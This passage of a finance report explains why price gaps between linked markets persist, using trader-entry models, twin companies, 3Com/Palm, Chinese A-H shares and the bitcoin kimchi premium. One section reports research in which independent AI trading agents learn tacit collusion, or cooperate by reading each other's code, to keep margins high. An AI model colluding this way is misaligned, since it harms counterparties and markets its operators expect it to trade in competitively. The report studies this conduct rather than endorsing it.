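Profits attract traders, so the number of traders depends on the cost of entry. In the credit example, each of n traders earns 45,000/(n + 1)² dollars a day. If staying ready to trade costs $5,000 a day, two traders can break even. At $450, nine can, and at $4.50, 99 can. Across these three cases, the part of the gap above the wedge falls from $0.50 to $0.15 to $0.015. It is proportional to the square root of the entry cost, so a hundredfold fall in that cost narrows it tenfold.

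Oehmke also lets traders decide whether to enter, and finds that fewer do so when markets are illiquid, which slows arbitrage further. Similarly, if both markets in the credit example were half as deep, only six traders could cover a daily cost of $450, and the gap would be $0.71 instead of $0.65. Zigrand also finds that as entry gets cheaper, price differences last longer on shallow markets. A new sandbox economy would probably be shallow.

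Software that can monitor prices and place orders is cheap to copy, which should lower the cost of entry. But a copy counts as a rival only if it pursues a separate profit. Ten copies that maximize one owner's total profit will together move 15,000 credits and leave the same $1.25 gap as one agent. Copying does help the owner get around a per-agent limit, since three agents limited to 5,000 credits each can move the full 15,000. A platform could prevent this only if it knew who owned each agent, and Hadfield and Koh describe the registration systems that would provide this information as missing.

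Copies of the same agent compete when they work for different owners, but they can also fail together. Hadfield and Koh warn that the copies may make correlated mistakes that do not cancel out. If one of nine independently built traders stops, the other eight adjust and the sandbox price rises from $8.92 to about $8.93. If all nine are copies and the same fault stops them, the price rises to $10.

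Easy copying may even reduce the number of rivals. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a labor market in which software agents could take several jobs at once. The agents with the best reputations took disproportionately more of the work, especially when all jobs required the same skill. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. The agents acted at random, so the concentration came from the market's rules. Arbitrage has no reputation scores, but speed or lower fees could give one trader a similar advantage.

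### When rivals learn to hold back

Nine competing traders each earn $450 a day. If they instead split the lone trader's 15,000 credits equally, each would earn $1,250. The gap would return to $1.25, and a $1 shock would again add only $0.10 to the outside price, so the nine would tie the markets together no better than one trader does.

If the traders met only once, this restraint would fail, because a trader who expected the others to hold back could raise its own quantity from about 1,700 credits to 8,300 and earn about $3,470 that day. But they meet every day. If the other eight responded by competing from then on, the trader would earn $800 a day less than under continued restraint, and would be worse off overall after three days.

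Algorithms may learn this kind of restraint without an agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent AI agents settled on prices above the competitive level in repeated price-setting games, as well as evidence from German gasoline stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. They also describe work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) on trading algorithms that learn by trial and error. Aggressive trading sometimes did badly because of random price movements, so the algorithms abandoned it too early and all ended up trading cautiously. Other researchers found that forcing algorithms to keep experimenting pushed prices back toward the competitive level. None of these studies concerns arbitrage between two markets, where anyone who can see both prices can spot a lasting gap.

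Hadfield and Koh raise two further possibilities. Agents that can read one another's source code can cooperate even in a game they play only once, which would remove the need for punishment. A company that sells trading agents to many customers could also profit by selling ones that keep margins high, so that rival customers would in effect collude through their supplier.

Chiu and colleagues observed the opposite tendency. When their simulated platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, language-model agents undercut one another and prices kept falling. The information available to agents may matter as much as the number of agents.

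A new trader can also undermine this restraint. If a tenth trader joins while the other nine keep moving 15,000 credits in total, it does best by moving 7,500, which narrows the gap from $1.25 to about $0.88 and earns it about $2,800 a day.

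## Price records of shares in one company listed twice

Testing theories about why price gaps last requires knowing the correct ratio between the two prices. For most goods that ratio is uncertain. Wheat in one port, for example, may differ in quality from wheat in another. When two shares are claims on the same company's cash flows, the terms of the claims fix the correct ratio, whatever the company is worth.

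Most large investors could buy either share in the pairs described here, so these pairs cannot show what happens when a market shuts traders out. They do allow a comparison between pairs in which holders can exchange one share for the other and pairs in which they cannot.

### Twin companies

In a dual-listed company, two firms from different countries combine their businesses by contract but keep separate shareholders and stock listings. *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* (Bedi, Richards and Tennant, 2003) identifies 14 of them. Firms chose this structure over an ordinary merger for reasons that included avoiding capital gains tax and keeping a national identity. Holders of one firm's shares typically cannot exchange them for the other's, as with Royal Dutch and Shell, the oldest pair.

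Given their 60:40 split of the cash flows, the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell is

gap = ln(value of Royal Dutch / (1.5 × value of Shell)),

where each value is the total for all of a firm's shares in a common currency. The gap is zero when the ratio is right. De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, calculated such gaps daily for 12 twin companies between 1980 and 2002. The Royal Dutch/Shell gap ranged from −36 percent to 20 percent. At the low point, Royal Dutch was worth only 1.04 times as much as Shell, and at the high point 1.83 times as much. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, was 10 percent.

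Across the 12 companies, this average ranged from about 4 percent to about 12 percent, and every company's gap exceeded 15 percent at some point. Yet the prices of twins moved closely together. Bedi and colleagues report that standard tests showed the two prices to be cointegrated for all six large pairs that still existed in early 2003. Two prices can evidently keep a stable long-run relationship despite large gaps that last for years.

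### Each share follows the market where it trades

Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, found that when two stocks are claims on the same profits, a stock's price rises relative to the other's when the market where it trades more heavily rises. Royal Dutch and Shell were claims on the same oil profits, but Royal Dutch traded relatively more in New York and Shell relatively more in London. When New York rose relative to London, Royal Dutch rose relative to Shell.

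De Jong and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger sample. They related the daily difference between the twins' returns to the returns of the two local share indexes and to the exchange rate. If the markets were fully integrated, the local indexes would have no effect. For Royal Dutch and Shell, a 1 percent rise in the Dutch index was associated with a gain of about 0.35 percent for Royal Dutch relative to Shell, and a 1 percent rise in the British index with a gain of about 0.5 percent for Shell relative to Royal Dutch. All 24 index effects across the 12 companies had the expected direction, and 22 were statistically significant.

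Some of this link could be mechanical, because a large company is part of its own local index. But a single company barely moves the S&P 500, so this is a poor explanation for why the American shares of the drug company SmithKline Beecham gained about 0.25 percent relative to its British shares when that index rose 1 percent.

The gaps also moved together across companies. The Royal Dutch/Shell gap had a correlation of 0.86 with the gap at Unilever, which makes food and soap. The two companies have little in common apart from the pair of stock markets on which they trade, so a defect in either company's contract is an unlikely cause. Froot and Dabora leave two explanations open. Changes in national sentiment may affect shares in proportion to how much local investors trade them, or investors may be rational but face barriers other than the cost of trading abroad.

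Bedi and colleagues studied four twin companies that merged their two sets of shares into one without otherwise changing the business. Each combined company's value then became more closely correlated with the market of its new main listing and less with the market it had left. They also cite Chan, Hameed and Lau (2003), who studied four Hong Kong companies in the Jardine Group. Those companies' exposure to the Hong Kong and Singapore markets changed greatly after they moved their main listing to Singapore. A twin's weight in international share indexes also shifts when its listing does, so trading by index funds may account for part of the change at the merged companies.

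### The returns and risks of waiting for a gap to close

De Jong and colleagues simulated a trader who buys the cheaper twin and sells borrowed shares of the more expensive one. The trader opens a position when the price gap passes 10 percent and closes it when the gap falls to 5 percent. Each purchase or sale costs about 0.45 percent, so the four trades to open and close a position cost about 1.8 percent of the value of one side. Borrowing the shares costs another 2 percent a year. A 10 percent gap far exceeds these costs, yet the trader would have held a position in Royal Dutch and Shell for about seven and a half years in total, a third of the period.

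The results depend heavily on how long the trader can wait.

| Longest wait allowed | Positions | Positions that lost money | Positions with margin calls | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 288 | 140 | 3 | 0.43% |
| 3 months | 184 | 57 | 9 | 1.06% |
| 1 year | 127 | 11 | 14 | 1.18% |
| No limit | 112 | 0 | 10 | 1.24% |

With no time limit, every position made money, but the longest lasted 1,322 trading days, or about five years. A trader who entered when the gap was 5 percent and waited for it to fall to 1 percent would have held one position for almost nine years. Margin calls, in which a broker demands more collateral, forced the simulated trader to sell part of a position just after the gap had widened. At Unilever the gap went from −10.2 percent in January 1980 to −39.1 percent in August 1981, then narrowed to −4.9 percent in May 1983. A trader who bet on convergence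 in January 1980 would eventually have been right, but would have had to hold the position while the gap widened.

These results fit the argument of De Long and colleagues that short horizons deter arbitrage. The strategy was also very risky for a trade with offsetting positions. With no time limit, its returns had an annual volatility of about 31 percent, compared with 22 percent for the S&P 500. Almost none of this risk came from movements in the wider market. A trader could in principle have reduced it by trading many pairs, but the Anglo-Dutch gaps were highly correlated, which limited the benefit.

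The simulated profits are less certain than the gaps. After adjustment for market risk, the one-year strategy earned 0.72 percent a month, but only 0.38 percent if the trader acted a day later, and 0.45 percent if commissions were twice as high. An earlier study by Rosenthal and Young, covering the 1980s, concluded that trading costs ruled out a profit. Bedi and colleagues still found large gaps in 2003, several years after Froot and Dabora had drawn attention to them, even though some institutions had tried to trade on them.

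### When twins merged their shares

During the study, six of the 12 companies announced that they would replace both sets of shares with one. After that, traders knew roughly when the two prices would have to be equal. The table shows the price gap just before each announcement and one day after it.

| Company | Average size of gap in earlier years | Gap before announcement | Gap one day later |
|---|---|---|---|
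| Dexia | 9.3% | −9.2% | −0.1% |
| Merita/Nordbanken | 7.1% | −5.4% | −0.1% |
| Zürich Allied/Allied Zürich | 11.9% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| ABB | 8.9% | 12.3% | 5.6% |
| SmithKline Beecham | 8.1% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Fortis | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Dexia, Merita/Nordbanken and Zürich provide the clearest evidence. Zürich's price gap fell to 0.3 percent on the second day. Fortis had almost no gap left. ABB and SmithKline Beecham promised extra payments to one group of shareholders, which can explain why some of their gap remained. Bedi and colleagues found that the gaps closed mostly because the cheaper share rose, while the more expensive one fell only modestly. The companies usually kept their main listing in the market where the shares had traded at a higher price.

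De Jong and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about when the prices would converge had deterred arbitrage, which fits the noise-trader account. But merging the shares also ends any differences between them in tax treatment, voting rights and ease of trading. If those differences had caused the gap, it would also have closed on the announcement.

### Tax, voting rights and liquidity

The price gaps before any merger give a better test of these explanations. A fixed difference in tax or voting rights would always push the gap in the same direction, but in 10 of the 12 companies the gap changed sign at least once. In the other two, Zürich and BHP Billiton, one twin was always more expensive, so a lasting difference between the shares could explain part of the gap.

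Tax is the strongest of the three explanations. Froot and Dabora considered six possible causes, including voting rights and currency movements, and found that only differences in how investors are taxed could explain some of the facts, though not all. De Jong and colleagues tested the tax explanation on 34 dates when both twins' shares began trading without the right to the next dividend, and found a significant change in the price gap on only one. Britain's abolition of a tax linked to dividends, which should have lowered the British twins' relative prices, had no significant effect either.

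Poor liquidity could justify a price gap of 10 percent only if the shares were very hard to trade quickly at close to the quoted price, but the difference between the buying and selling price of the median twin share was 0.4 percent. De Jong and colleagues cannot rule out that investors doubted the contracts between the twins, but they found no sign of this in assessments by law firms and regulators.

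### Depositary receipts

Traders can convert between American depositary receipts and home-market shares, which they cannot do with twin shares. Gagnon and Karolyi's *Multi-market trading and arbitrage* (2010) compared simultaneous American and home-market prices for 506 companies from 35 countries. The average gap was 4.9 basis points, or about 2.5 cents on a $50 share.

That figure exaggerates the contrast with twins if gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Averaged that way, the Royal Dutch/Shell gap was only 0.86 percent, although its typical size was 10 percent. De Jong and colleagues offer a fairer comparison in their summary of an earlier version of Gagnon and Karolyi's study, where typical gaps between cross-listed shares and home shares are below 1 percent. The smallest average among the 12 twins was four times that.

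Comparing different companies leaves room for other explanations, but seven of the 12 twin companies also had both of their shares traded in the United States. De Jong and colleagues found that each twin's American price closely followed its home price. Yet the gap between the two twins was about as large in American trading as at home, even though both shares traded in dollars and during the same hours. Shell's price in New York stayed near its price in London, for example, while Royal Dutch and Shell remained far apart within New York. This is the cleanest evidence on what convertibility does, because the company, the investors and the currency are the same and only the possibility of exchange differs.

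Convertibility does not remove price gaps entirely. Gagnon and Karolyi found that the gaps on cross-listed shares were sometimes large. They were wider where holding a position cost more, even after allowing for trading costs and restrictions on foreign investors.

### 3Com and Palm: too few shares to borrow

Two prices can stay apart even when traders know the date they should converge, if traders cannot sell the expensive share. On March 2, 2000, the network equipment company 3Com sold about 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of hand-held computers, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders within the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, and 3Com closed at $81.81. The Palm shares attached to one 3Com share were worth about $145, which implied a value of minus $63 a share for everything else 3Com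 owned, although it held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Lamont and Thaler examine the case in the study that Chicago Booth summarizes.

The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, but a short seller first has to find an owner willing to lend shares, and there is no central market for borrowing them. The seller pays the lender a fee, and the lender can ask for the shares back at any time. 3Com held 95 percent of Palm but could not easily lend its stake, partly because lending it might have made the handover taxable. Individual investors, whose shares are harder to borrow, owned more than half of the shares sold to the public.

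Option prices show how much these obstacles cost. A trader can reproduce a short sale by buying a put, which is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and selling a call, which is the right to buy it at that price. On March 17, doing this with options that expired in November was equivalent to selling Palm at $39.12, when the share itself cost $55.25. Calculated from option prices instead of Palm's share price, the implied value of 3Com's other business was slightly positive. Palm's shares were far too expensive relative to 3Com's, but a trader who had to pay the high cost of shorting them would have made little or no profit.

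The highest borrowing fee on record for Palm was 35 percent a year, far below the 119 to 147 percent that option prices implied. Lamont and Thaler attribute the difference to the difficulty of finding shares to borrow, the risk that a lender recalls them, and the extra collateral that brokers require when the price rises.

High costs explain why arbitrageurs did not push Palm's price down, but not why anyone paid it, since a buyer could have bought 3Com instead without borrowing anything. Such one-sided trades also matter in companies with two classes of shares that have equal rights to cash flows. Schultz and Shive (2009), in *Mispricing of Dual-Class Shares*, found that buying one class while short selling the other was only a small part of how investors responded to price gaps. Lamont and Thaler reject the usual defense of Palm's buyers, that the handover might never have happened, because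 investors could also have bought Palm through options, which did not depend on the handover, for 23 percent less than the share price.

The case was extreme but not unique. Among 18 similar share sales between 1996 and 2000, Lamont and Thaler found six in which the parent company was clearly worth less than its stake in the subsidiary. All six subsidiaries were technology companies.

Palm's gap narrowed as more shares became available to borrow. Short sellers had sold 19 percent of the publicly traded shares by the first reporting date, 45 percent a month later and 148 percent by mid-July. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again. The implied value of 3Com's other business first turned positive after 47 trading days, just after 3Com announced the handover date. Both the larger supply of shares and the fixed date may have helped close the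 gap.

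## Price records of Chinese companies listed on the mainland and in Hong Kong

Some Chinese companies had issued one class of shares on the mainland and another in Hong Kong. Few investors could buy both, whereas most large investors could buy either Royal Dutch or Shell. In November 2014 the authorities opened a trading link between Shanghai and Hong Kong, and in December 2016 they added Shenzhen. These links let investors buy across the border but gave them no way to convert one share into the other, so the Chinese price records show what happened to the price gap when only access widened.

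### Two shares with the same dividends

According to *Volatility Spillovers in China's Real Estate Crisis* (2026), A shares are shares of companies incorporated in mainland China that trade in Shanghai or Shenzhen. H shares are shares of such companies that trade in Hong Kong. Carpenter, Whitelaw and Zou note in their slides *The A-H Premium and Implications for Global Investing in Chinese Stocks* (2017) that both carry the same dividends and voting rights. More than 200 companies had both A and H shares by the end of October 2026, according to research by the broker CITIC Securities summarized in 金融界's *中信证券：AH两地上市公司数量或仍将快速提升 AH价差研究愈发重要* (2026).

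Before Stock Connect linked the two markets, mainland residents held most A shares, and foreigners could buy them only through a program for approved institutions. H shares were open to investors around the world. Stock Connect lets investors on each side trade the other side's shares through their own exchange. However, the owner of an H share still cannot convert it into an A share, whereas the owner of a depositary receipt can convert it into the share behind it.

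The A-H premium is the A-share price divided by the H-share price in the same currency, minus one. The Hang Seng Stock Connect China AH Premium Index tracks the average premium. An index value of 100 means equal prices (Li 2025, *How will HK stocks react to the five-year-low A-H price gap?*), so 130 means that A shares cost 30 percent more on average. The index is weighted toward banks, insurers and energy companies, according to Allianz Global Investors' *Interpreting China*, and small companies can have very different premiums. On December 1, 2026, Northeast Electric's premium was 1,351.61 percent, according to 中金在线's *智通AH统计|12月1日* (2026), so its A share cost about 14.5 times as much as its H share.

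The premium was larger in the past. Carpenter and colleagues found that the median A share cost five times as much as its H share at the start of their sample in 2002, and about 1.5 times as much a few years later. The index then spiked to about 200 in 2008, according to Allianz Global Investors.

### Required returns

If the dividends are the same, the prices can differ because the two groups of investors demand different returns for holding the share. In the standard formula for a dividend that grows steadily,

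price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth rate).

If a share will pay a dividend of 5 next year and the dividend grows 4 percent a year after that, investors who require an 8 percent return would pay 125 and investors who require 10 percent would pay about 83. The premium is 50 percent. Without growth, the prices would be 62.5 and 50, and the premium would be 25 percent.

Mainland investors may have accepted lower returns because they had few alternatives to bank deposits, an explanation Fernald and Rogers proposed in 2002 for an older class of shares. Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea more directly. On the mainland, shares that swing more with the market earned higher returns between 1995 and 2016, but in Hong Kong they did not between 2002 and 2016. Companies tended to have a smaller premium if their A shares moved strongly with the mainland market, and a larger one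 if their H shares moved strongly with the Hong Kong market. Both results are in the direction expected if investors in the two markets required different returns. The H shares of companies with large premiums also later earned more than the same companies' A shares, but a slowly corrected pricing error would produce the same pattern.

### Size, liquidity and information

Company size alone explained 45 percent of the differences in premium between companies in Carpenter and colleagues' data for 2002 to 2016. Illiquidity alone explained 33 percent, but it mattered much less once they took size into account. With all their variables, including price swings in each market, they explained 74 percent, or 80 percent after allowing for industry. CITIC Securities explained 62 percent of the differences for 2015 to 2022 using industry, size, dividends, and differences in liquidity and volatility.

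These figures are about why some companies have larger premiums than others. The regression's constant term captures the general level of the premium, so a model can explain most of the differences between companies without explaining why A shares cost more on average.

The effect of company size is also hard to interpret, because small companies' shares are harder to trade and outsiders know less about those companies. Several studies of Chinese shares have taken the size effect as a sign of unequal information. Zhang, Qi and Chung (2021), in *The Impact of the Shanghai-Hong Kong Stock Connect Program*, report Fang's 2014 objection that investors on both sides could already reach each other's market to some extent, and that the premium stayed very large even as information technology improved. A better version of the information explanation is that investors interpret the same news differently.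 Jia and colleagues found in 2017 that mainland investors favored domestic analysts, while Hong Kong investors favored foreign ones.

Liu and Tang (2026), in the preprint *Market Efficiency and the Heterogeneous Impact of Financial Liberalization*, estimate that companies that listed on the mainland first had premiums about 9 percentage points lower than those that listed in Hong Kong first. They suggest that the existing A price gave Hong Kong investors a reference point, or that stricter mainland approval had already produced a public record. Only 14 of their 67 companies listed on the mainland first.

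### Speculation, short-sale limits and the supply of shares

Individual investors account for about 80 percent of trading in A shares, according to Carpenter and colleagues. When short selling is difficult, pessimists who own no shares cannot push the price down, so optimists set it. In 2009, Mei, Scheinkman and Xiong linked this to high prices and heavy trading on the mainland. Zhang and colleagues add that mainland rules limiting daily price changes and banning the sale of shares on the day of purchase make arbitrage harder. Their regression includes no measure of these rules, so this explanation is a judgment, with no estimate of the size of the effect.

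Trading volume provides a rough test of speculation. Liu and Tang estimate that the premium rises by 1.7 percentage points for each unit of relative turnover, which compares how actively the two shares trade. Relative turnover was typically about 1, so a rise to 3 would add about 3.4 points in the same month. Liu and Tang treat turnover as a measure of liquidity, though, and heavy trading could indicate either that or speculation. Carpenter and colleagues instead looked at shares that had recently made a very large one-day gain, which appeal to people who like lotteries. On the mainland such shares later earned poor returns, which suggests that buyers overpaid, but the measure did little to explain the A-H premium.

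Scarcity could also raise the price of A shares. *Hong Kong -- Shanghai Connect / Hong Kong -- Beijing Disconnect* (2016) points out that almost all companies with both listings had issued more H shares than A shares. Carpenter and colleagues found smaller premiums where the tradable supply of A shares was larger relative to that of H shares, but Liu and Tang found no significant effect. The question is hard to settle partly because estimates of supply disagree. For nearly the same companies, Zhang and colleagues put the average supply of tradable A shares at 0.45 times that of H shares, while Liu and Tang put it at 2.9 times.

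### Dividend tax and currency expectations

A heavier tax on H-share dividends would also make A shares more valuable relative to H shares, but only up to a limit. If H dividends bore a 20 percent tax and A dividends bore none, investors who required the same return would pay 20 percent less for the H share, and the A share would trade at a 25 percent premium. A tax that applied equally to all companies would raise every company's A-to-H price ratio by the same proportion, so it could not explain premiums that range from below zero to more than 1,000 percent.

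A dividend tax should matter most for companies with high dividend yields, but Carpenter and colleagues found smaller premiums at those companies. They tested dividend yields, not tax rates, so the result is only indirect evidence against the tax explanation. A high yield may also narrow the gap because owners of the cheaper share earn more while they wait for the prices to converge.

Expected currency movements could have a larger effect. Companies pay H-share dividends in renminbi, China's currency, while the shares trade in Hong Kong dollars. If investors expect a one-time 5 percent fall in the renminbi, the H share should be about 5 percent cheaper. If they expect the renminbi to lose 2 percent every year indefinitely, the formula above gives a premium of 50 percent for the growing company. Wang and Jiang found in 2004 that the H-share discount increased with expectations of devaluation.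 But Fong, Wong and Yong found in 2008 that expectations of a stronger renminbi also widened the gap, by raising A prices while hardly affecting H prices. The two findings don't fit a single currency effect that always works in the same direction.

### What happened after Stock Connect opened

Stock Connect began on November 17, 2014, seven months after regulators announced it. If the barrier between the two groups of investors had caused the premium, buyers on each side should have moved toward the cheaper share, narrowing the premium. Zhang and colleagues measured daily premiums for 68 Shanghai companies from January 2013 to December 2016 and found that they widened instead.

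| Companies by market value | Average A-H premium before Stock Connect | Average premium afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 122.5% | 144.8% |
| Middle third | 30.9% | 89.8% |
| Largest third | 1.1% | 46.6% |
| All | 39.7% | 90.2% |

The change was large at the biggest companies, whose A shares had often been cheaper than their H shares. Their median A-share premium rose from −5.6 percent to 32 percent.

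Zhang and colleagues found that the premium fell after the announcement of Stock Connect in April 2014, as one would expect if traders anticipated convergence, and rose only after trading began. Liu and Tang found no announcement effect in monthly data. They estimate that the opening of Stock Connect raised the premium by 18.4 percentage points, against an average premium of 68.3 percent.

The effect of access on the premium depended on how well the market priced each company's shares, which Liu and Tang measured by adding the estimated differences between buying and selling prices for its A and H shares. At the average total of 1.5 percent, their equation implies that access raised the premium by about 20 points. At 2.1 percent the rise is about 47 points. The estimates imply that access narrowed the gap only where trading was already cheap, with a total below about 1.1 percent.

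None of this shows that Stock Connect caused the widening. Zhang and colleagues note that a boom in mainland shares, which they attribute to the government, began at about the same time. Liu and Tang found no effect in a placebo test that used November 2016 as a false opening date for Stock Connect. That rules out some gradual trends, but it cannot separate Stock Connect from a boom that began in the same month. Their regression also gives each calendar year its own average, so the estimated effect comes from comparing the last weeks of 2014, when the boom was under way, with the rest of that year. They also found that the premium rose by about 9.5 points during the market crash of June and July 2015.

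Jiang and Sohn (2016) used companies listed in Shenzhen and Hong Kong, which Stock Connect did not yet cover, as a comparison group and concluded that prices had converged overall. Burdekin and Siklos (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of the November 2014 Shanghai-Hong Kong Stock Connect*, object that Shenzhen companies are smaller and more focused on technology, so the two groups might have diverged anyway. Fan and Wang (2017), using the premium index, also found that the gap narrowed. Zhang and colleagues, like most of the other studies they review, found that the premium widened. They suspect that differences in the sample explain part of the disagreement.

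Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the price ratio rose by about 6 percent for the Shanghai link and changed by almost zero for the Shenzhen link. But the Shenzhen link opened in December 2016, the last month of their sample, so their data contain almost no information about it.

### Why access did not close the gap

A mainland investor who buys an H share for 10 when the A share costs 13 cannot sell it in Shanghai for 13, but does get a higher dividend yield. If both shares pay 0.50 a year, the H share yields 5 percent and the A share 3.8 percent. But if the premium then rises from 30 to 34 percent, the H share loses about 3 percent relative to the A share, which cancels more than two years of the extra yield. Buying the cheaper share is therefore a convergence trade, and it is risky because the gap has no set date to close.

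In Liu and Tang's monthly estimates, about 69 percent of an unusual rise in the premium remains after one month, so about half remains after two. The premium returns to the company's own usual level, not to zero. Chan and Kwok likewise found in 2016 that the A and H prices moved together substantially after the link opened, even as the premium rose.

When Stock Connect began, a mainland investor needed at least 500,000 yuan in an account to buy in Hong Kong, which excluded most individuals. Daily and total quotas capped purchases in each direction, and fewer than 600 Shanghai companies were eligible. Burdekin and Siklos report that Stock Connect accounted for less than 5 percent of trading in Hong Kong in early 2016. They argue that even if money could move freely, prices would not become equal as long as investors in the two cities valued companies differently.

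Burdekin and Siklos also found that trading from Hong Kong into Shanghai was lower when the premium was higher, with a correlation of about −0.4, possibly because investors avoided A shares when they were expensive. Burdekin and Siklos's account of the premium's path is less reliable. They describe the premium as disappearing in mid-2016, but Zhang and colleagues measured an average premium of 88.5 percent for that year.

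Average trading from Hong Kong into the mainland has since grown, reaching 212.4 billion yuan a day in 2025 and between 380 and 390 billion in the first part of 2026, according to Caixin's *Foreign Demand for Mainland Stocks Drives Record Stock Connect Volumes* (2026). The premium narrowed for part of that time but widened again later in 2026.

### Reversals and state buying, 2024 to 2026

The table lists index values and the price gap at CATL, an electric-car battery maker whose H shares have cost more than its A shares. The February 2024 and April 2026 figures come from Yulu Ao's South China Morning Post article, *Premium for mainland China shares erodes*.

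| Date | Premium index | CATL's H share compared with its A share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 157.89 (high) | |
| June 17, 2025 | 128.34 | about 15% more expensive |
| April 2026 | below 120 | about 43% more expensive |
| October 27, 2026 | 134.26 (high during the day) | |
| November 6, 2026 | 129.58 | about 28% more expensive |

Two other technology companies, GigaDevice and Montage, also had H shares that were more expensive than their A shares in April 2026, by 25 and 14 percent. Several explanations for the A premium cannot account for these gaps, because limits on short selling A shares, a shortage of A shares, mainland savers with nowhere else to invest and a heavier tax on H dividends all make the A share more expensive. These factors may still affect CATL's prices, but something stronger must be pushing the other way.

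The reversal has precedents. The largest companies in Zhang and colleagues' study had a negative median premium before Stock Connect, and Carpenter and colleagues listed Conch Cement's A share at 0.92 times the price of its H share in 2017. Ao reports that global investors have been revaluing Chinese technology companies, which fits the idea that each share's price depends on which investors want it. That idea could explain a gap in either direction, so it is hard to refute without separate evidence of what each group of investors is willing to pay.

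Restricted access does not explain the CATL gap either. Traders can buy the cheaper Shenzhen share, so anyone with that access who pays 43 percent more in Hong Kong does so by choice, as Palm's buyers did when they could have bought 3Com.

In October 2026 the index widened again. A Bloomberg report in Mint attributed part of the change to state-backed funds, known to traders as the "national team", which buy mainland shares to steady the market. This buying supports A shares but not H shares, and traders cannot directly transfer the extra demand to Hong Kong because nobody can convert one kind of share into the other. On November 30, The Standard's *Hong Kong shares close higher on November's last trading day* reported that the national team was still supporting mainland shares.

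Factors other than state buying also affected the premium. 东方财富网's *AH股溢价走阔 两地定价逻辑分化* (2026), an article from the Securities Times, reports that Hong Kong shares fell much further than mainland ones in October. The premium widened by an average of 16.6 points at 49 technology manufacturers and 9.4 points at 35 financial companies. Analysts blamed a stronger dollar, higher US interest rates and weak global sentiment about AI, all of which affect Hong Kong more. Trading through the link between the two markets might have narrowed the gap, but mainland investors withdrew a net HK$27.95 billion from Hong Kong shares that month, which helped to widen it.

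These are analysts' interpretations, not tests, but they fit the reported fund flows. The Securities Times article and a strategist quoted in Mint both describe money flowing into mainland exchange-traded funds.

### Betting on the gap

A trader who expects the A premium to shrink buys the H share and shorts the A share, or uses derivatives that have the same effect. Limits on short selling make this trade harder, because the trader has to borrow the A share. Someone who made the trade across the index in April 2026, when it was just under 120, and held until its high on October 27 would have lost more than 10 percent on the H side if A prices had not changed.

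Mint reports that investors in CATL took the opposite positions, buying the Shenzhen share and shorting the Hong Kong share. They were betting that CATL's buybacks of its mainland shares and the national team's support would raise the A price. State buying therefore narrows CATL's gap, although it widens the average one. Short positions in the Hong Kong shares reached 26 percent, twice their level in May. A trader who opened the position in April, at a gap of 43 percent, would have gained about 10 percent on the short side by November 6 if the A price had stayed the same, but would first have had to hold through losses because the gap did not peak until late June.

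CITIC Securities suggests betting on differences between companies instead. Its model predicts a premium for each company, and the strategy is to trade when the actual premium is more than 25 points away from the prediction. It leaves out the largest fifth of companies, where the signal works less well. The broker reports good results on past data but warns that the model cannot explain premiums that have causes specific to one company.

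## Price records of bitcoin in South Korea and abroad

Unlike an H share, which cannot be turned into an A share, a bitcoin can be sent from an American exchange to a Korean one, often within hours. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose transfers are recorded in a public ledger, the blockchain, by a worldwide network of computers. The coins are identical in both countries, yet the Korean price, converted from won into dollars, has often been higher. Traders call this gap the kimchi premium. *Bitcoin Microstructure and the Kimchi Premium* (Choi, Lehar and Stauffer, 2019) compares daily prices on Korbit, a Korean exchange, with dollar prices on Bitstamp. From January 2016 to February 2018 the Korean price was 4.73 percent higher on average, and in January 2018 the gap reached 54.48 percent.

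### The trade step by step

If bitcoin costs $10,000 in the United States and the premium in South Korea is 10 percent, a trader could buy one coin, send it to a Korean exchange, sell it for won worth $11,000, convert the won into dollars and send the money home. The table lists the obstacles to this trade in 2017 and 2018.

| Step | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Buy bitcoin with dollars | Little, for a trader with money abroad |
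| Send the coin to Korea | Usually 5 to 10 hours, during which the price can fall |
| Sell it for won | The seller needs a Korean bank account and phone number |
| Convert the won and send the dollars out | $3,000 per transfer and $50,000 per person per year |

The blockchain caused little of the delay in the second step. A transfer typically entered the ledger in about 11 minutes, but exchanges took hours to process it. When the newspaper Chosun Ilbo tried the trade on December 26, 2017, moving the coins took nine hours. The premium was then about 28 percent, enough to compensate for considerable price risk.

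Foreigners usually cannot get past the third step. Choi and colleagues describe the account requirements as almost impossible to meet on a short visit. They also found forum users looking for Korean partners, including one user who proposed meeting at an airport. Tiger Research, an industry research firm, lists similar requirements: residence in Korea, a local phone number and a bank account in the holder's verified name.

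A Korean resident can sell the bitcoin but then has to get the money out of the country. Someone who used the whole $50,000 annual allowance for sending money abroad would make about $4,500 a year before fees at a 10 percent premium. Without the limit, a trader who repeated the trade daily with $10,000 would earn that much in five days. At the average premium of 4.73 percent, using the full allowance would have earned less than $2,300 a year.

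*Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (Makarov and Schoar, 2019) reports that people and companies can move more than $50,000 a year only if they document their reasons, and that the authorities may refuse. Tiger Research adds that prosecutors have used the foreign exchange law against large premium trades, although that law doesn't define cryptocurrencies. The trade is therefore a conversion trade with its last step blocked. The trader can move bitcoin across the border freely, but the profit builds up in won and the trader runs out of dollars to start again.

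### Fees, delays and capital controls

Choi and colleagues tested how closely the daily premium and the size of the gap between euro and dollar prices followed the costs and risks of the trade. The table gives the share of daily variation that each factor explained.

| Factor | Korea | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee for a bitcoin transfer | 45% | 11% |
| Volatility of the bitcoin price | 25% | 16% |
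| Number of trades on the local exchange | 23% | 8% |
| Time for a transfer to enter the blockchain | 2% | 1% |
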